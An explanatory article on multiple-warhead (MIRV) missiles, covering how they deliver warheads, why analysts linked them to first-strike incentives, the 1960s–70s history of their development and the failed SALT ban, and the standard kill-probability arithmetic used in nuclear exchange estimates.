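# Multiple-warhead missiles, first-strike incentives and the effort to return to one warhead per missile

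## Missiles, warheads and the incentive to strike first

A multiple independently targetable reentry vehicle, or MIRV, is one of several nuclear warheads carried on one missile that separate in flight to hit different targets. The United States put the first MIRVed missile into service in 1970, and the Soviet Union followed within a few years. Britain, France and China now have them too. Many analysts came to think that land-based MIRVed missiles gave an advantage to whichever side attacked first, and Washington and Moscow eventually tried to go back to one warhead per land-based missile. They signed a treaty to do so, START II, in 1993, but it never took effect. The United States made the change anyway, but Russia did not. New START, the last treaty to limit the two arsenals, expired in February 2026, and American experts are now debating whether to put the extra warheads back, according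 to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress.

### Warheads and what carries them

A warhead is the part of a nuclear weapon that explodes. On a long-range missile, it travels inside a reentry vehicle, a cone that shields it from the heat of reentering the atmosphere. Writers often use "warhead" and "reentry vehicle" interchangeably. Intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) are launched from land, and submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs) are launched from underwater. Heavy bombers carry bombs or cruise missiles. A ballistic missile burns its fuel early in flight, and its warheads then coast like thrown stones.

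Some countries move part of their ICBM force around on trucks, but the United States keeps all of its ICBMs in silos, which are underground concrete structures built to withstand a nuclear blast. It has 400 Minuteman III missiles, with one warhead each, spread among 450 silos. Bunn and Tsipis (1983), in *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack*, reported that the Minuteman silos of their day could probably withstand a shock wave of up to 2,000 pounds per square inch. To destroy one, a half-megaton warhead (some thirty times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb) had to explode within about 300 metres. An error of a few hundred metres, which hardly matters against a city, therefore decides whether an attack on a silo works.

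### How one missile reaches several targets

The main rocket of an ICBM burns for only the first three to five minutes of a flight that lasts about half an hour. While it burns, gyroscopes and accelerometers measure the forces on the missile, and a computer combines their readings with a stored model of the earth's gravity to calculate the missile's position and speed. A missile with one warhead then only has to release it at the right moment, at the right speed and in the right direction. The warhead falls freely, without engine or guidance, and re-enters the atmosphere at about 7,000 metres per second. Winds and the uneven burning of its nose cone then push it slightly off course.

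A MIRVed missile carries a small manoeuvring stage above its main rocket, formally called the post-boost vehicle and usually known as the "bus". After the main rocket has burnt out and dropped away, the bus fires its own small engine until it is on a path that ends at the first target, and releases a warhead. It then changes its speed or direction slightly and releases another, which coasts to a different place. The bus repeats this until it is empty, which takes a few minutes in all. The National Security Archive's *Multiple Independently Targetable Reentry Vehicles (MIRVs)* traces the bus to space vehicles of the early 1960s that could place several satellites in different orbits. Releasing warheads is a similar task, because a warhead's path is in effect an orbit that meets the ground.

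Small changes of course are enough because the bus makes them so high up and so early. In Time's *Weapons*, an early report on the bus, the Pentagon's research chief John Foster explained that these changes would land warheads hundreds of miles apart, and that the attacker could also send every warhead to the same city. Some MIRVed missiles can hit targets up to 1,500 kilometres apart, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017). The targets must lie within the missile's "footprint", the area the bus can reach, and a heavier load shortens the range. Ruchonnet (1976), in *MIRV*, a formerly secret history from the Livermore weapons laboratory, described four arrangements for the Minuteman III of that time. They held two or three warheads, with or without clouds of chaff to confuse enemy radar, and could attack one, two or three targets.

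The multiple reentry vehicle (MRV), an older and simpler device, also carries several warheads but cannot aim them separately, so it spreads them around a single target. This is useful against a city but of little use against silos several kilometres apart, which is why independent targeting matters so much in what follows.

### Attacks on weapons, and who goes first

Strategists divide targets into two classes. *The Lure and Pitfalls of MIRVs* (Krepon, Wheeler and Mason, 2016) defines a countervalue target as one that an adversary values but that poses no military threat, such as a city, and a counterforce target as one that does pose a threat, such as a missile base. A country that means only to threaten cities needs only a modest number of warheads, and they can be inaccurate. A counterforce attack on a large arsenal requires many accurate warheads and knowledge of where the targets are.

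A weapon's ability to destroy the other side's missiles also depends on what the other side does. Leitenberg, writing on American counterforce capability, points out that a weapon may for years be able to destroy missiles on open ground, then lose that ability when the other side moves them into hardened silos. During the half-hour of the attack, the government under attack can wait until it is over, or it can launch under attack, which means firing its missiles after it has detected the incoming warheads and before they arrive. If it launches, many of the attacker's warheads fall on empty silos.

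A first strike is an attack meant to destroy the other side's forces before it can use them. A second strike is retaliation with whatever forces survive. Nuclear deterrence depends mainly on the second strike, because an attack looks pointless if the victim can still devastate the attacker afterwards. In the 1970s and 1980s both superpowers had ample ability to do this. Glasser (1986), in *Nuclear Pre-emption and Crisis Stability, 1985-1990*, cites an American defence secretary's estimate that retaliation could destroy at least 200 Soviet cities, with about a third of the population.

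Glasser argues that although no political goal is worth the loss of 200 cities, a government may still have a reason to strike first if it believes that war is coming whatever it does. In his hypothetical case, an American first strike followed by Soviet retaliation leaves 50 million Americans dead, while a Soviet first strike leaves 100 million dead. In ordinary times, both figures are reasons for peace. But a president who felt sure that Soviet missiles would be launched within the hour would have a reason to fire first, because 50 million fewer Americans would die.

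Crisis stability is a condition in which neither side gains by attacking first, even if it thinks war is likely. Even a modest gain can be dangerous, because mutual suspicion strengthens the incentive to attack. Glasser quotes the economist Thomas Schelling's story of a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both men may want the burglar just to leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot. Governments in a crisis also take precautions, such as putting missiles on alert and dispersing bombers, which look to outsiders much like preparations for an attack.

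An incentive to strike first can exist without MIRVs. Glasser's most widely accepted example of crisis instability is the 1950s, when both sides kept their strategic forces in bombers at a few bases. A 1954 study by Albert Wohlstetter for the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, found that a Soviet first strike could destroy 85 percent of the American bomber force. The danger came from keeping many weapons at a few known, vulnerable sites, and land-based missiles with multiple warheads brought it back in another form.

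Arms-race stability means that neither side feels pressure to build more weapons, and a change that improves crisis stability can weaken it. If a country replaces each ten-warhead missile with ten single-warhead missiles in ten silos, its warhead total stays the same, but an enemy must hit ten times as many silos to destroy the same number of warheads. This makes a surprise attack less attractive, but the enemy may respond by building enough new warheads to target all the new silos. MIRVs have a poor record on arms-race stability too. Krepon and colleagues judged that they did more than any other technical advance of the Cold War to enlarge the arsenals. Even Ruchonnet, whose history calls the weapon "fully justifiable", thought that the American programme had probably contributed to the arms race.

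### The case against multiple warheads on land

Bunn and Tsipis wrote that MIRVs might give an attacker a "double advantage". One MIRVed missile can destroy several enemy missiles, so an attacker can strike the other side's whole ICBM force with part of its own and hold the rest in reserve. If the enemy's missiles are also MIRVed, destroying each one eliminates several warheads.

When missiles carry single warheads, the side that strikes first is at a disadvantage. The Air & Space Forces Association's *The Rise and Semi-Fall of MIRV* (2010) notes that the missiles of the 1950s and 1960s were so inaccurate that an attacker had to commit several weapons to each target and would have run out before the enemy did. Better accuracy reduces the number needed, but an attacker who uses two warheads on a silo that holds one still disarms itself faster than its victim. If the silo holds ten, the same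 two warheads can destroy all ten. Analysts measure this advantage by the exchange ratio, the expected number of enemy warheads destroyed for each one used.

Ruchonnet accepted part of this as early as 1976. The history lists a stronger first strike among the weapon's advantages, but gives as its "inherent disadvantage" that it leaves fewer hard targets to draw enemy fire. A country that puts three warheads on each missile needs only a third as many silos for the same number of warheads, which saves money but also leaves the enemy fewer silos to destroy. As a remedy, Ruchonnet suggested making the missiles mobile, by rail, road, water or air.

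Silos contribute to both advantages. When a missile is launched from a fixed, carefully surveyed silo, its starting position is known almost exactly, which helps its warheads land within the few hundred metres required. The victim's silos cannot move either, so the attacker can find them years in advance, assign warheads to them, and be confident that they will still be there when it strikes. Hardening a silo with more concrete forces the attacker to be more accurate or to send more warheads, but does not hide the silo.

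Packing warheads together is not harmful in itself, as submarines at sea illustrate. An American ballistic-missile submarine carries up to 20 Trident missiles, usually with four or five warheads each. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation puts the average at 90 warheads per boat, as many as ninety Minuteman silos hold. An enemy that cannot track the boat on patrol cannot target it, so its owner can wait to launch. In port, however, the boat is a fixed target, and destroying it would eliminate far more warheads than destroying any silo.

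Multiple-warhead missiles on submarines can still create an incentive to strike first, however, because they may threaten the other side's silos. In 1983 Bunn and Tsipis reported that experts thought SLBMs too inaccurate for this, partly because a moving submarine's position and speed are known less exactly than a silo's. The Trident II missiles that American submarines carry today are accurate enough for counterforce attacks. A MIRVed force at sea can therefore give its owner the means to strike first while presenting few targets to the enemy. American policy has nonetheless treated submarines and silos very differently. In its 2010 review of nuclear policy, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, the Defense Department described submarines and their missiles as the most survivable part of the force, and said that ICBMs add to stability when they carry a single warhead.

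### Temptation and fear

The phrase "first-strike incentive" covers two distinct motives. One is the temptation to attack for advantage, which a country could feel even if its own missiles were perfectly safe, as long as it could destroy the other side's. The other is the fear of losing one's weapons by waiting, usually called "use them or lose them". Even a country whose missiles were too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city could have this fear if an enemy could destroy them on the ground. MIRVed missiles in silos create the first motive for the enemy and the second for their owner.

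Temptation and fear also lead to different mistakes. The temptation to strike first can lead to a deliberate attack, but a government may reject the idea after thinking it over. Fear can lead a government that wants no war to fire because of a false alarm, with minutes to decide. Such a launch is still possible. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads stood on high alert on ballistic missiles in January 2026, nearly all Russian or American.

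Podvig (2021), in *In defense of silo-based ICBMs*, disputes the argument that multiple warheads create an incentive to strike first, because it assumes that both sides plan to fight a nuclear war by destroying each other's missiles. He says the Soviet leadership decided in 1969 to build its forces for retaliation after an attack. A government with that plan expects to lose most of its missiles, so it feels no pressure to "use or lose" them. If only a handful out of 200 will survive, it would much rather each carried ten warheads than one. By the 1980s, more accurate American missiles had made it doubtful that enough silos would survive, so the Soviet Union prepared to launch after the first nuclear explosions on its territory but before the remaining warheads arrived. Podvig considers this much safer than launching on warnings from radars and satellites alone.

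This is a serious objection to the "use them or lose them" half of the argument, but a weaker one to the rest. If the number of silos is fixed, by treaty or by cost, putting ten warheads on each missile does allow the surviving missiles to retaliate more heavily. But if the number of warheads is fixed, the owner does better to spread them over more silos, because the attacker then has to hit every one. The other side also cannot rely on its rival's plans, because it does not see them. Lalwani and Wheeler (2016), in *The Second Coming of MIRVs*, observe that a country may add warheads because it wants a first-strike capability or because it is worried about its second strike, and that adversaries may misread the reason. Podvig does not extend his defence to the United States. He argues that it plans to limit damage by striking the other side's forces and relies on launching at the first warning,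 and that more warheads on its ICBMs would add to an already considerable counterforce capability.

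## Why multiple warheads were built and not banned, 1960 to 1975

Between 1960 and 1964, several American programmes with different purposes produced the parts for the MIRV. By 1962 the weapons laboratories could make thermonuclear warheads small enough for a Minuteman to carry more than one, according to the National Security Archive, and engineers were already developing the space vehicles on which the bus was later based. The Air Force was developing a new warhead, the Mark 12, but its approved design did not yet allow each warhead to be aimed separately.

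The Navy, by contrast, wanted a missile that would be better at getting through defences around Soviet cities, and in November 1963 it began to plan one to succeed Polaris, its first submarine missile. The following summer, an Air Force contractor came up with the idea of aiming each warhead separately. In November 1964 the Defense Department decided to develop a MIRV for the Minuteman, and ordered the Navy to put one on its new missile too, with more accurate guidance. According to *The Origin of MIRV*, a case study from the 1980s, the order made destroying hardened targets a design goal, a change that few people even inside the Navy's programme were fully aware of. President Johnson announced the missile, now called Poseidon, in January 1965 without using the word MIRV. The public learnt more in September 1967, when Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, described the weapon to *Life*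 magazine.

The Air Force at first resisted MIRVs. Green and Long, in the Stimson Center's collection *The Lure and Pitfalls of MIRVs*, describe officers who distrusted a "complicated gadget" and disliked trading one large explosion for several small ones. (The Minuteman III would carry three 170-kiloton warheads, while earlier Minutemen had carried a single warhead of about 1.2 megatons.) MIRVs also weakened the service's case for buying more missiles, since each missile could now do the work of several. The Air Force accepted MIRVs once that case had become hopeless and the Defense Department had agreed to pay for a new multi-megaton warhead as well.

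Some observers concluded that nobody could have stopped the MIRV because so many programmes contributed to it. The physicist Herbert York took this view in *The Origins of MIRV* (1973), a report for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. He thought that an order to halt one line of development would only have pushed the work into another. *The Origin of MIRV* rejects this view. Soviet engineers had also learnt, for their early Venus probes, to eject a second vehicle from a satellite in orbit, yet the Soviet Union did not deploy a MIRV until the mid-1970s. In Washington, officials had asked for a weapon that could hit several targets, and other officials then decided to buy it. York's argument is more persuasive about the research, which no single office controlled, than about deployment, which needed a budget and a decision.

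### Soviet defences or more targets

The usual explanation is that the United States built MIRVs to defeat Soviet missile defences. In the 1960s the Soviet Union began to build an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system around Moscow, designed to fire interceptors at incoming warheads. Western governments called the system Galosh. John Foster of the Pentagon gave this explanation for MIRVs to a House subcommittee, whose findings appeared in the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Diplomatic and Strategic Impact of Multiple Warhead Missiles* (1969). Galosh interceptors carried such powerful warheads that one explosion might destroy a cluster of American warheads. Warheads that flew further apart would survive, and enough of them would use up the interceptors.

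A year earlier, Foster had given the Senate a different account, in which planners choosing targets for the Minuteman force in 1961 and 1962 found more aim points than missiles. He said the MIRV was "originally generated to increase our targeting capability rather than to penetrate ABM defenses", and that planners later found it would also work against those defenses. In March 1969 Senator Claiborne Pell suggested to Melvin Laird, President Nixon's defense secretary, that the MIRV was a response to the Galosh system around Moscow. Laird said he would like to agree but could not, because Congress had begun funding the work before anyone knew of the system. Albert Wohlstetter, who had written the 1954 bomber study, testified that year that MIRVs were a reaction to "dispersed, vulnerable targets", according to Michael Krepon's essay for the Stimson Center.

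Laird's answer deserves weight because it did not help his case. Critics linked the weapon to a first strike, and Soviet defences would have been the most reassuring reason he could give for building it. His answer does not settle the matter, because a government can prepare for a defence it only expects, as the Navy was doing in 1963. Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, treats the Moscow system as the trigger for the American programme, but dates the start of the system's construction to the summer of 1966, more than a year after Johnson had announced Poseidon. The wish to cover more targets seems to have come first for the Minuteman, while the Navy seems to have been worried first about defences.

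The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, wanted an American ABM system and many more ICBMs. McNamara opposed both, and MIRVs gave him an argument against each. He could argue that an attacker with MIRVs would always be able to overwhelm a defence, and he could cover more targets while holding the number of ICBMs at 1,054. He gave both reasons together in *Life*. Historians disagree about whether he supported MIRVs. *The Origin of MIRV* calls him a strong supporter, while Kieninger counts him among the programme's opponents, who feared that the Soviet Union would have to copy it.

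### Ten small warheads against one large one

In 1967 Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, compared for Congress a single ten-megaton warhead with one of the first MIRV loads, the ten 50-kiloton warheads planned for Poseidon. The ten small warheads would destroy ten times as many airfields, unprotected missile sites and other soft targets, but only 1.2 to 1.7 times as many hardened silos. *The Origin of MIRV* reports these figures but leaves their reference blank.

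Ten 50-kiloton warheads together have only a twentieth of the explosive power of one ten-megaton warhead, but this hardly matters against airfields. A fairly weak blast wrecks an airfield, so a 50-kiloton warhead can miss by a wide margin and still succeed, while a ten-megaton warhead wastes most of its power. The ten smaller warheads can therefore destroy ten airfields.

Destroying a silo requires a much closer hit. The distance at which a warhead can crush a given silo grows only with the cube root of its explosive power. The large warhead is 200 times as powerful as a small one, so it can miss by nearly six times as much and still destroy the silo. With the guidance of the time, most of the small warheads would have landed too far away. If the large warhead was almost certain to destroy its one silo, Nitze's figures imply that each small one had only a 12 to 17 percent chance of doing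 so.

Better accuracy makes small warheads far more effective against silos. The strategic analyst Desmond Ball later calculated the odds for a 50-kiloton warhead attacking a silo built to withstand 300 pounds per square inch, roughly the strength of Soviet silos in the early 1970s. If half of all warheads landed within about an eighth of a mile of the target, one warhead would have a 62 percent chance of destroying the silo, so ten warheads sent against ten silos would destroy about six. Three warheads aimed at the same silo would have a 95 percent chance of destroying it.

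Whether Poseidon threatened Soviet silos therefore depended on its guidance as well as its number of warheads. In April 1969 Laird asked for money to make the missile significantly more accurate, but withdrew the request that year under pressure from the Senate. The administration tried again in the next defence budget, but Congress refused to pay.

### The chance to stop

The United States made its first MIRV flight test on 16 August 1968. Washington and Moscow were about to open negotiations on strategic weapons, but the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia that month and the talks did not begin. Nixon took office in January 1969 and waited until November to start the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). Testing continued in the meantime. By June 1969 the Air Force had flown seven MIRVed Minutemen and planned 21 more tests over the next year.

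The delay mattered because each side could detect the other's MIRVs only during flight tests. Radar and satellites could track a test missile as it released several warheads, but once a missile was in its silo, nobody outside could tell how many it carried. A ban that both sides could check therefore had to stop the tests before either side trusted its new weapon enough to deploy it. The House subcommittee called this moment the "point of no return". After it, each government would have to assume that the other was deploying MIRVs, and would respond in kind.

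The subcommittee held its hearings in July and August 1969, when 113 members of the House were sponsoring resolutions for a moratorium. It concluded in October that neither side had yet reached the point of no return, and that MIRVs might increase the temptation to strike first. Some witnesses warned that the Soviet Union could cheat, for example by releasing only one warhead in a test, launching from deep inside its territory, or hiding the warheads in a cloud of chaff. The subcommittee thought a ban would need extra rules about how each side tested its missiles, and urged the administration to negotiate a ban within SALT.

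Pentagon officials argued that it might already be too late. The Soviet Union had tested its largest missile, the SS-9, with three warheads, and Foster told the subcommittee that he could not rule out that these were ready to deploy as a MIRV. Krepon says the three warheads were forerunners of MIRVs and could not be aimed independently. Foster conceded that he knew nobody in the intelligence agencies who thought the Soviet tests were complete.

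In April 1969, Senator Edward Brooke, a Massachusetts Republican, urged Nixon to propose an immediate halt to MIRV tests. Henry Kissinger, the president's national security adviser, told Nixon that a moratorium would limit his options. In August, the Senate split evenly on whether to stop Safeguard, the new American ABM system, and Vice President Agnew broke the tie in Safeguard's favor. In April 1970, senators voted 72 to 6 for a nonbinding resolution by Brooke calling for an immediate suspension of offensive and defensive strategic weapons deployments.

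Gerard Smith, who ran the US arms control agency and led the SALT delegation, made the same case from inside the government. His plan, "Stop Where We Are", would have frozen the number of ICBM launchers and banned both MIRVs and ABM systems. He told Nixon in July 1969 that leaving a weapon out of an agreement would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". His agency had already calculated that 400 Soviet SS-9s with eight accurate warheads each could send 3,200 warheads against the Minuteman force. The Joint Chiefs replied that a ban on MIRVs or on testing them meant controlling technology, which was "neither feasible nor desirable", according to the State Department's *Minutes of a Review Group Meeting*. Nixon did not allow Smith to present the plan, so nobody knows whether Moscow would have accepted it.

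### Two proposals that could not meet

In March 1970 Nixon asked his officials to prepare four possible positions for the talks. The State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 49* shows that only one included a ban on MIRVs. The department's political-military bureau favoured that position. Spiers (1970), in *Preferred Limitations in SALT*, warned that the American lead would not last, because the SS-9 could lift seven times as much as a Minuteman. He estimated that without limits the Soviet Union could have 3,300 warheads able to destroy hardened targets by the end of the decade. He also recognised that Moscow might refuse a ban, because the United States had done enough testing to deploy MIRVs without further tests and a ban would stop the Soviet Union from catching up.

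The two delegations exchanged proposals in Vienna in April. The United States proposed to ban the testing and deployment of MIRVs but not their production, and demanded on-site inspection. The Soviet Union proposed to ban production and deployment but not testing, without any inspection.

Each proposal favored the side that made it. The American one would have let the United States keep stockpiling a weapon it had already tested, ready to install if the treaty collapsed, while barring the Soviet Union from testing one at all. It would also have sent foreign inspectors to Soviet missile bases, which Moscow had always refused. The Soviet proposal would have let Soviet engineers complete their tests, and the Americans would have had to trust that no Soviet factory was making MIRVs, since satellites cannot see indoors.

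Kieninger concludes from the American records that Nixon and Kissinger needed a proposal that would satisfy Congress but wanted Moscow to refuse it, so they added on-site inspection, which they knew the Soviets would reject. The State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting* suggest that in 1969 Nixon had seen inspection more as a bargaining chip, to be raised and given up only in return for something. But in Vienna he did not trade it for a test ban, although advisers with no obvious stake in the outcome had urged him to drop it. John McCloy, who chaired the president's advisory committee on arms control, told him that American intelligence could monitor a ban without inspectors, and Kissinger's own scientific advisers agreed. In June 1970 McCloy wrote to Nixon that the American position almost guaranteed "a new round of arms competition".

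Smith wrote in his memoirs that cynics might suspect the two governments of secretly cooperating to keep their MIRVs while appearing to offer a ban. He gave no evidence that they did, and they had no need to, because each could protect its own programme by asking for terms the other would not accept. By the summer of 1970 the United States had finished its tests, and Moscow no longer had anything to gain from a test ban.

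### What the 1972 agreements limited

Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements in Moscow in May 1972. The ABM Treaty allowed each country two defensive sites, one around its capital and one at an ICBM field, with 100 interceptors at each. The Interim Agreement capped launchers for five years. According to the official Defense Department history, the United States could keep 1,054 ICBMs and the Soviet Union 1,618, and neither agreement limited MIRVs or the number of warheads.

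Missile defences were the easiest subject to settle. Both sides feared an expensive race to build them, and in 1970 the Soviet delegation quickly accepted an American proposal to restrict them to the two capitals. That December, the Soviet Union offered to sign an agreement on missile defences alone, according to *Nixon and Arms Control* (University of Virginia Press). The United States also insisted on some limit on Soviet offensive missiles. Silos and submarines were suitable to limit because they could be counted by satellite.

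Warheads could no longer be counted, and the White House did not want to limit them anyway. The Soviet Union had more launchers, and American MIRVs made up for it. Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, used this argument to defend the agreement to Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, saying the United States would have about 5,900 missile warheads to the Soviet Union's 3,700. The advantage depended on the Soviet Union not deploying its own MIRVs. Kissinger's office expected criticism on this point, and its *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972) list the likely objection that "nothing has been done to reduce the offensive threats we face".

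The ABM Treaty also tested the two explanations for the MIRV. If the weapon's main purpose was to penetrate defences, the United States had much less need of it once the treaty had limited each side to 200 interceptors. In March 1974 James Schlesinger, by then defense secretary, told the Senate that the United States would not deploy MIRVs in the absence of ABM systems, and needed only research on them in case Moscow broke the treaty. But the United States was already deploying them, and eventually replaced 550 Minutemen with the MIRVed version. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had advised Kissinger, recalled that the government never really considered giving them up. The Soviet Union also built MIRVs, although it had no extensive American defence to overcome, a puzzle that prompted Ruchonnet's history. Deployment on this scale is hard to explain as mere insurance against a broken treaty.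 After 1972, the desire to hit more targets and to keep up with the other side explains the programmes better than missile defence does.

### Deployment and Kissinger's regret

The United States deployed MIRVs on land in 1970 and at sea in 1971. The Soviet Union began flight-testing them in the summer of 1973. Kieninger dates the first Soviet deployment to 1974, while *The Origin of MIRV* dates it to 1974 or 1975 for ICBMs and 1978 for submarine missiles. The dates and Soviet figures in the table come from *The Origin of MIRV*, and the American warhead figures come from the Stimson Center collection.

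| Missile | Country | MIRVs deployed | Warheads | Power of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III | United States | 1970 | 3 | 170 kilotons |
| Poseidon (submarine) | United States | 1971 | up to 14 | 40 kilotons |
| SS-17 | Soviet Union | 1975 | 4 | 750 kilotons |
| SS-19 | Soviet Union | 1975 | 6 | 550 kilotons |
| SS-18 | Soviet Union | 1976 | 8 to 10 | 550 to 900 kilotons |

The larger Soviet missiles could carry more warheads than the Minuteman, and much more powerful ones, as Smith's agency had warned. Kissinger was worried before any of them were deployed. In March 1973 he told an American negotiator that even equal numbers of MIRVs would not help, because "that just makes it a first strike world again". In May he asked Brezhnev for a freeze that would have left the United States with MIRVed ICBMs and the Soviet Union with none. Brezhnev flatly rejected it, and Kissinger admitted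 in private that the American position was so cynical that it embarrassed him. In November 1974 Brezhnev and President Ford agreed at Vladivostok on a ceiling of 1,320 MIRVed missiles each, far more than either country then had.

After that meeting, Kissinger told reporters at a background briefing, "I wish I had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully". In *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (Arms Control Wonk, 2016), Krepon traces the remark to this briefing. He considers it less than candid because everyone involved had known what would follow, though writers often quote it as a confession of oversight. The records that Kieninger cites support Krepon's view. In June 1969 Kissinger was already discussing signs of a Soviet MIRV programme, which he called a "massive problem" for his effort to prevent a ban.

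Even if Kissinger foresaw the consequences, he may have been unable to avoid them. William Hyland, a close aide, later called the refusal to ban MIRVs the key decision in the history of SALT I and thought it had damaged American security. But he doubted that Nixon and Kissinger could have forced a MIRV ban and a strict ABM limit on the Pentagon and then persuaded Moscow to accept them. Hyland's doubt about their chances is fair, but it does not explain why they never made an offer that Moscow might have accepted. In 1983 Kissinger himself proposed a return to single-warhead missiles.

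## How the exchange arithmetic works

On 23 April 1969 two witnesses gave the Senate Armed Services Committee different estimates of how many Minuteman missiles would survive a Soviet surprise attack in the mid or late 1970s. George Rathjens, who had headed a group that evaluated weapons for the Pentagon, expected a quarter to survive, while Albert Wohlstetter expected about five percent. The Nixon administration had just assigned its ABM system, Safeguard, to defend the Minuteman silos, so the case for Safeguard seemed to depend on which of them was right.

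The two men had compared notes the day before, so Wohlstetter could say where they differed. *Nuclear Heuristics* (2009), a collection of writings by Wohlstetter and his wife Roberta, includes his testimony and a later supplement. Both men assumed an attack by 500 SS-9s, with the same accuracy and reliability. Rathjens put four one-megaton warheads on each missile and took the American silos to be two-thirds stronger than the official estimate, which gave each arriving warhead about a 60 percent chance of destroying its silo. Wohlstetter assumed three five-megaton warheads per missile and used the official silo strength, which raised the chance to nearly 99 percent. These changes cut the share of silos surviving from 25 percent to 16. Reprogramming accounted for the rest of the gap. Wohlstetter thought that Soviet commanders could quickly learn which of their missiles had failed and fire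 others in their place, which brought the survivors down to about 5 percent.

Wohlstetter later asked the Operations Research Society of America, a professional body for analysts, to examine how his opponents had conducted themselves. Its 1971 report supported him, although five of its thirteen officers and council members opposed publication. The Federation of American Scientists' *Operations Research Society of America (ORSA) Goes Political* (1971), a newsletter from a group critical of Safeguard, printed a reply in which Rathjens called the mathematics "essentially trivial" and said that the two estimates differed because he and Wohlstetter disagreed about what the Soviet Union could build in six years. Wohlstetter's own breakdown supports Rathjens on this point, since every step from 25 percent to 5 came from a changed assumption. Neither man predicted the actual weapons very well. The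 Soviet MIRVs that arrived in the mid-1970s were on new missiles, and the largest, the SS-18, carried more and smaller warheads than either had assumed.

Outsiders had trouble checking either estimate because the figures for accuracy and reliability were secret. Davis and Schilling (1973), in *All You Ever Wanted To Know About MIRV and ICBM Calculations*, explained the variables and methods and tried to reconstruct the calculations of Wohlstetter, Rathjens and the Pentagon's John Foster. They then applied the same methods to the SALT limit on SS-9s and to the threat that American MIRVs posed to Soviet silos. Leitenberg surveys more than 40 major models of a Soviet-American exchange. The basic calculation needs only a few formulas.

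### One warhead against one silo

The calculation starts with two distances. The first is the lethal radius, the greatest distance at which a given warhead will destroy a given silo. Hafemeister's *Science and society test VIII*, a set of worked problems for physics teachers, puts it at about 335 metres for a 0.75-megaton warhead and a silo that can withstand 2,000 pounds per square inch. Making the silo two and a half times as strong reduces the radius only to about 245 metres.

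The second distance, the circular error probable (CEP), measures accuracy. It is the radius of a circle around the target within which half the warheads will land. Some of the others will land far outside it. Wohlstetter warned against treating the CEP as the distance by which every warhead misses, which he compared to assuming that every student scores at the 50th percentile on an exam.

If the misses scatter around the target in the usual bell-shaped pattern, the chance that one warhead lands within the lethal radius is

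single-shot kill probability = 1 − 0.5^((lethal radius ÷ CEP)²)

Washburn's *Notes on Firing Theory* (2000) derives this formula for a "cookie cutter" weapon, which destroys everything inside a fixed radius and nothing outside it. Real damage does not stop so sharply. Washburn concedes that the assumption is often unrealistic but says that practically all analysis rests on it.

When the lethal radius equals the CEP, the formula gives a kill probability of 50 percent, as the definition of CEP requires. The probability is 94 percent when the lethal radius is twice the CEP and 16 percent when it is half the CEP. Hafemeister's example is an SS-18 warhead with a CEP of 0.15 nautical miles, or about 278 metres. Its lethal radius of 335 metres is about 1.2 times the CEP, so the formula gives about 63 percent. Hafemeister gets 65 percent from a slightly different approximation of the blast.

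Accuracy matters more than explosive power, because a warhead's lethal radius grows only with the cube root of its power. Wohlstetter calculated that making a missile slightly more than twice as accurate has the same effect as making its warhead ten times as powerful. In Washburn's example, a one-megaton warhead with a CEP of a quarter of a nautical mile has a 49 percent chance of destroying a silo built to withstand 1,000 pounds per square inch. If the CEP were one nautical mile, the attacker would need sixteen such warheads to have the same chance.

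So far the calculation assumes that the warhead arrives. Some missiles will fail to launch or will break down in flight, so the next step is to multiply the single-shot kill probability by the missile's reliability, the share of missiles that work. The result is the kill probability, p:

p = reliability × single-shot kill probability

With 80 percent reliability, Hafemeister's 65 percent falls to 52 percent. He also finds that cutting the CEP by a tenth raises p by about 11 percent, while a tenth more reliability raises it by 10 percent and a tenth more explosive power by less than 4 percent.

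However accurate a missile is, p cannot be higher than its reliability. This is why reprogramming made such a difference in 1969. The five-megaton warheads in Wohlstetter's calculation were almost certain to destroy any silo they reached, so most of the silos that survived would have done so because a Soviet missile failed.

### Several warheads against one silo

An attacker can improve its chances by sending more than one warhead to the same silo. The silo survives only if all of them fail. If each has a chance p of success, and one failure does not make another more likely, the chance that k warheads destroy the silo is

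1 − (1 − p)^k

The physicist Steven Weinberg, another of Safeguard's opponents, used this reasoning in 1969. He supposed that 2,100 reliable warheads would arrive at 1,050 American silos, two at each. Wohlstetter inferred that Weinberg had given each warhead an 80 percent chance of destroying its silo. Both warheads would then fail at 4 percent of the silos, leaving 42 missiles, the number Weinberg gave.

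Each extra warhead sent to the same silo adds less than the one before. If p is 0.78, the first warhead gives a 78 percent chance of destroying the silo. A second raises this by 17 percentage points and a third by about 4. An attacker short of warheads therefore destroys more silos by sending one to each before sending a second to any. Ralph Lapp, a scientist whose calculations against Safeguard appeared in leading newspapers, assumed that the Soviet Union would send two warheads to each silo it attacked. This was one reason he found that 76 percent of the Minutemen would survive. Wohlstetter called the tactic absurd. With a 99 percent single-shot kill probability, a second warhead would raise the chance of destroying one silo from 99 to 99.99 percent. Sending it to another silo instead would give a 98 percent chance of destroying both.

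Richard Garwin nevertheless thought that anyone planning a first strike would want enough warheads to send two to every silo, to avoid depending on reprogramming, which he considered possible in principle but complicated. If warheads always destroy the silos they reach and a fifth of the missiles fail, an attacker who sends two warheads to each of 100 silos uses 200 warheads and destroys 96 silos. An attacker who sends one to each, sees every failure and replaces it, destroys practically all of them with about 125. Reprogramming saves warheads, but the attack then depends on receiving accurate reports of failures within minutes and acting on them.

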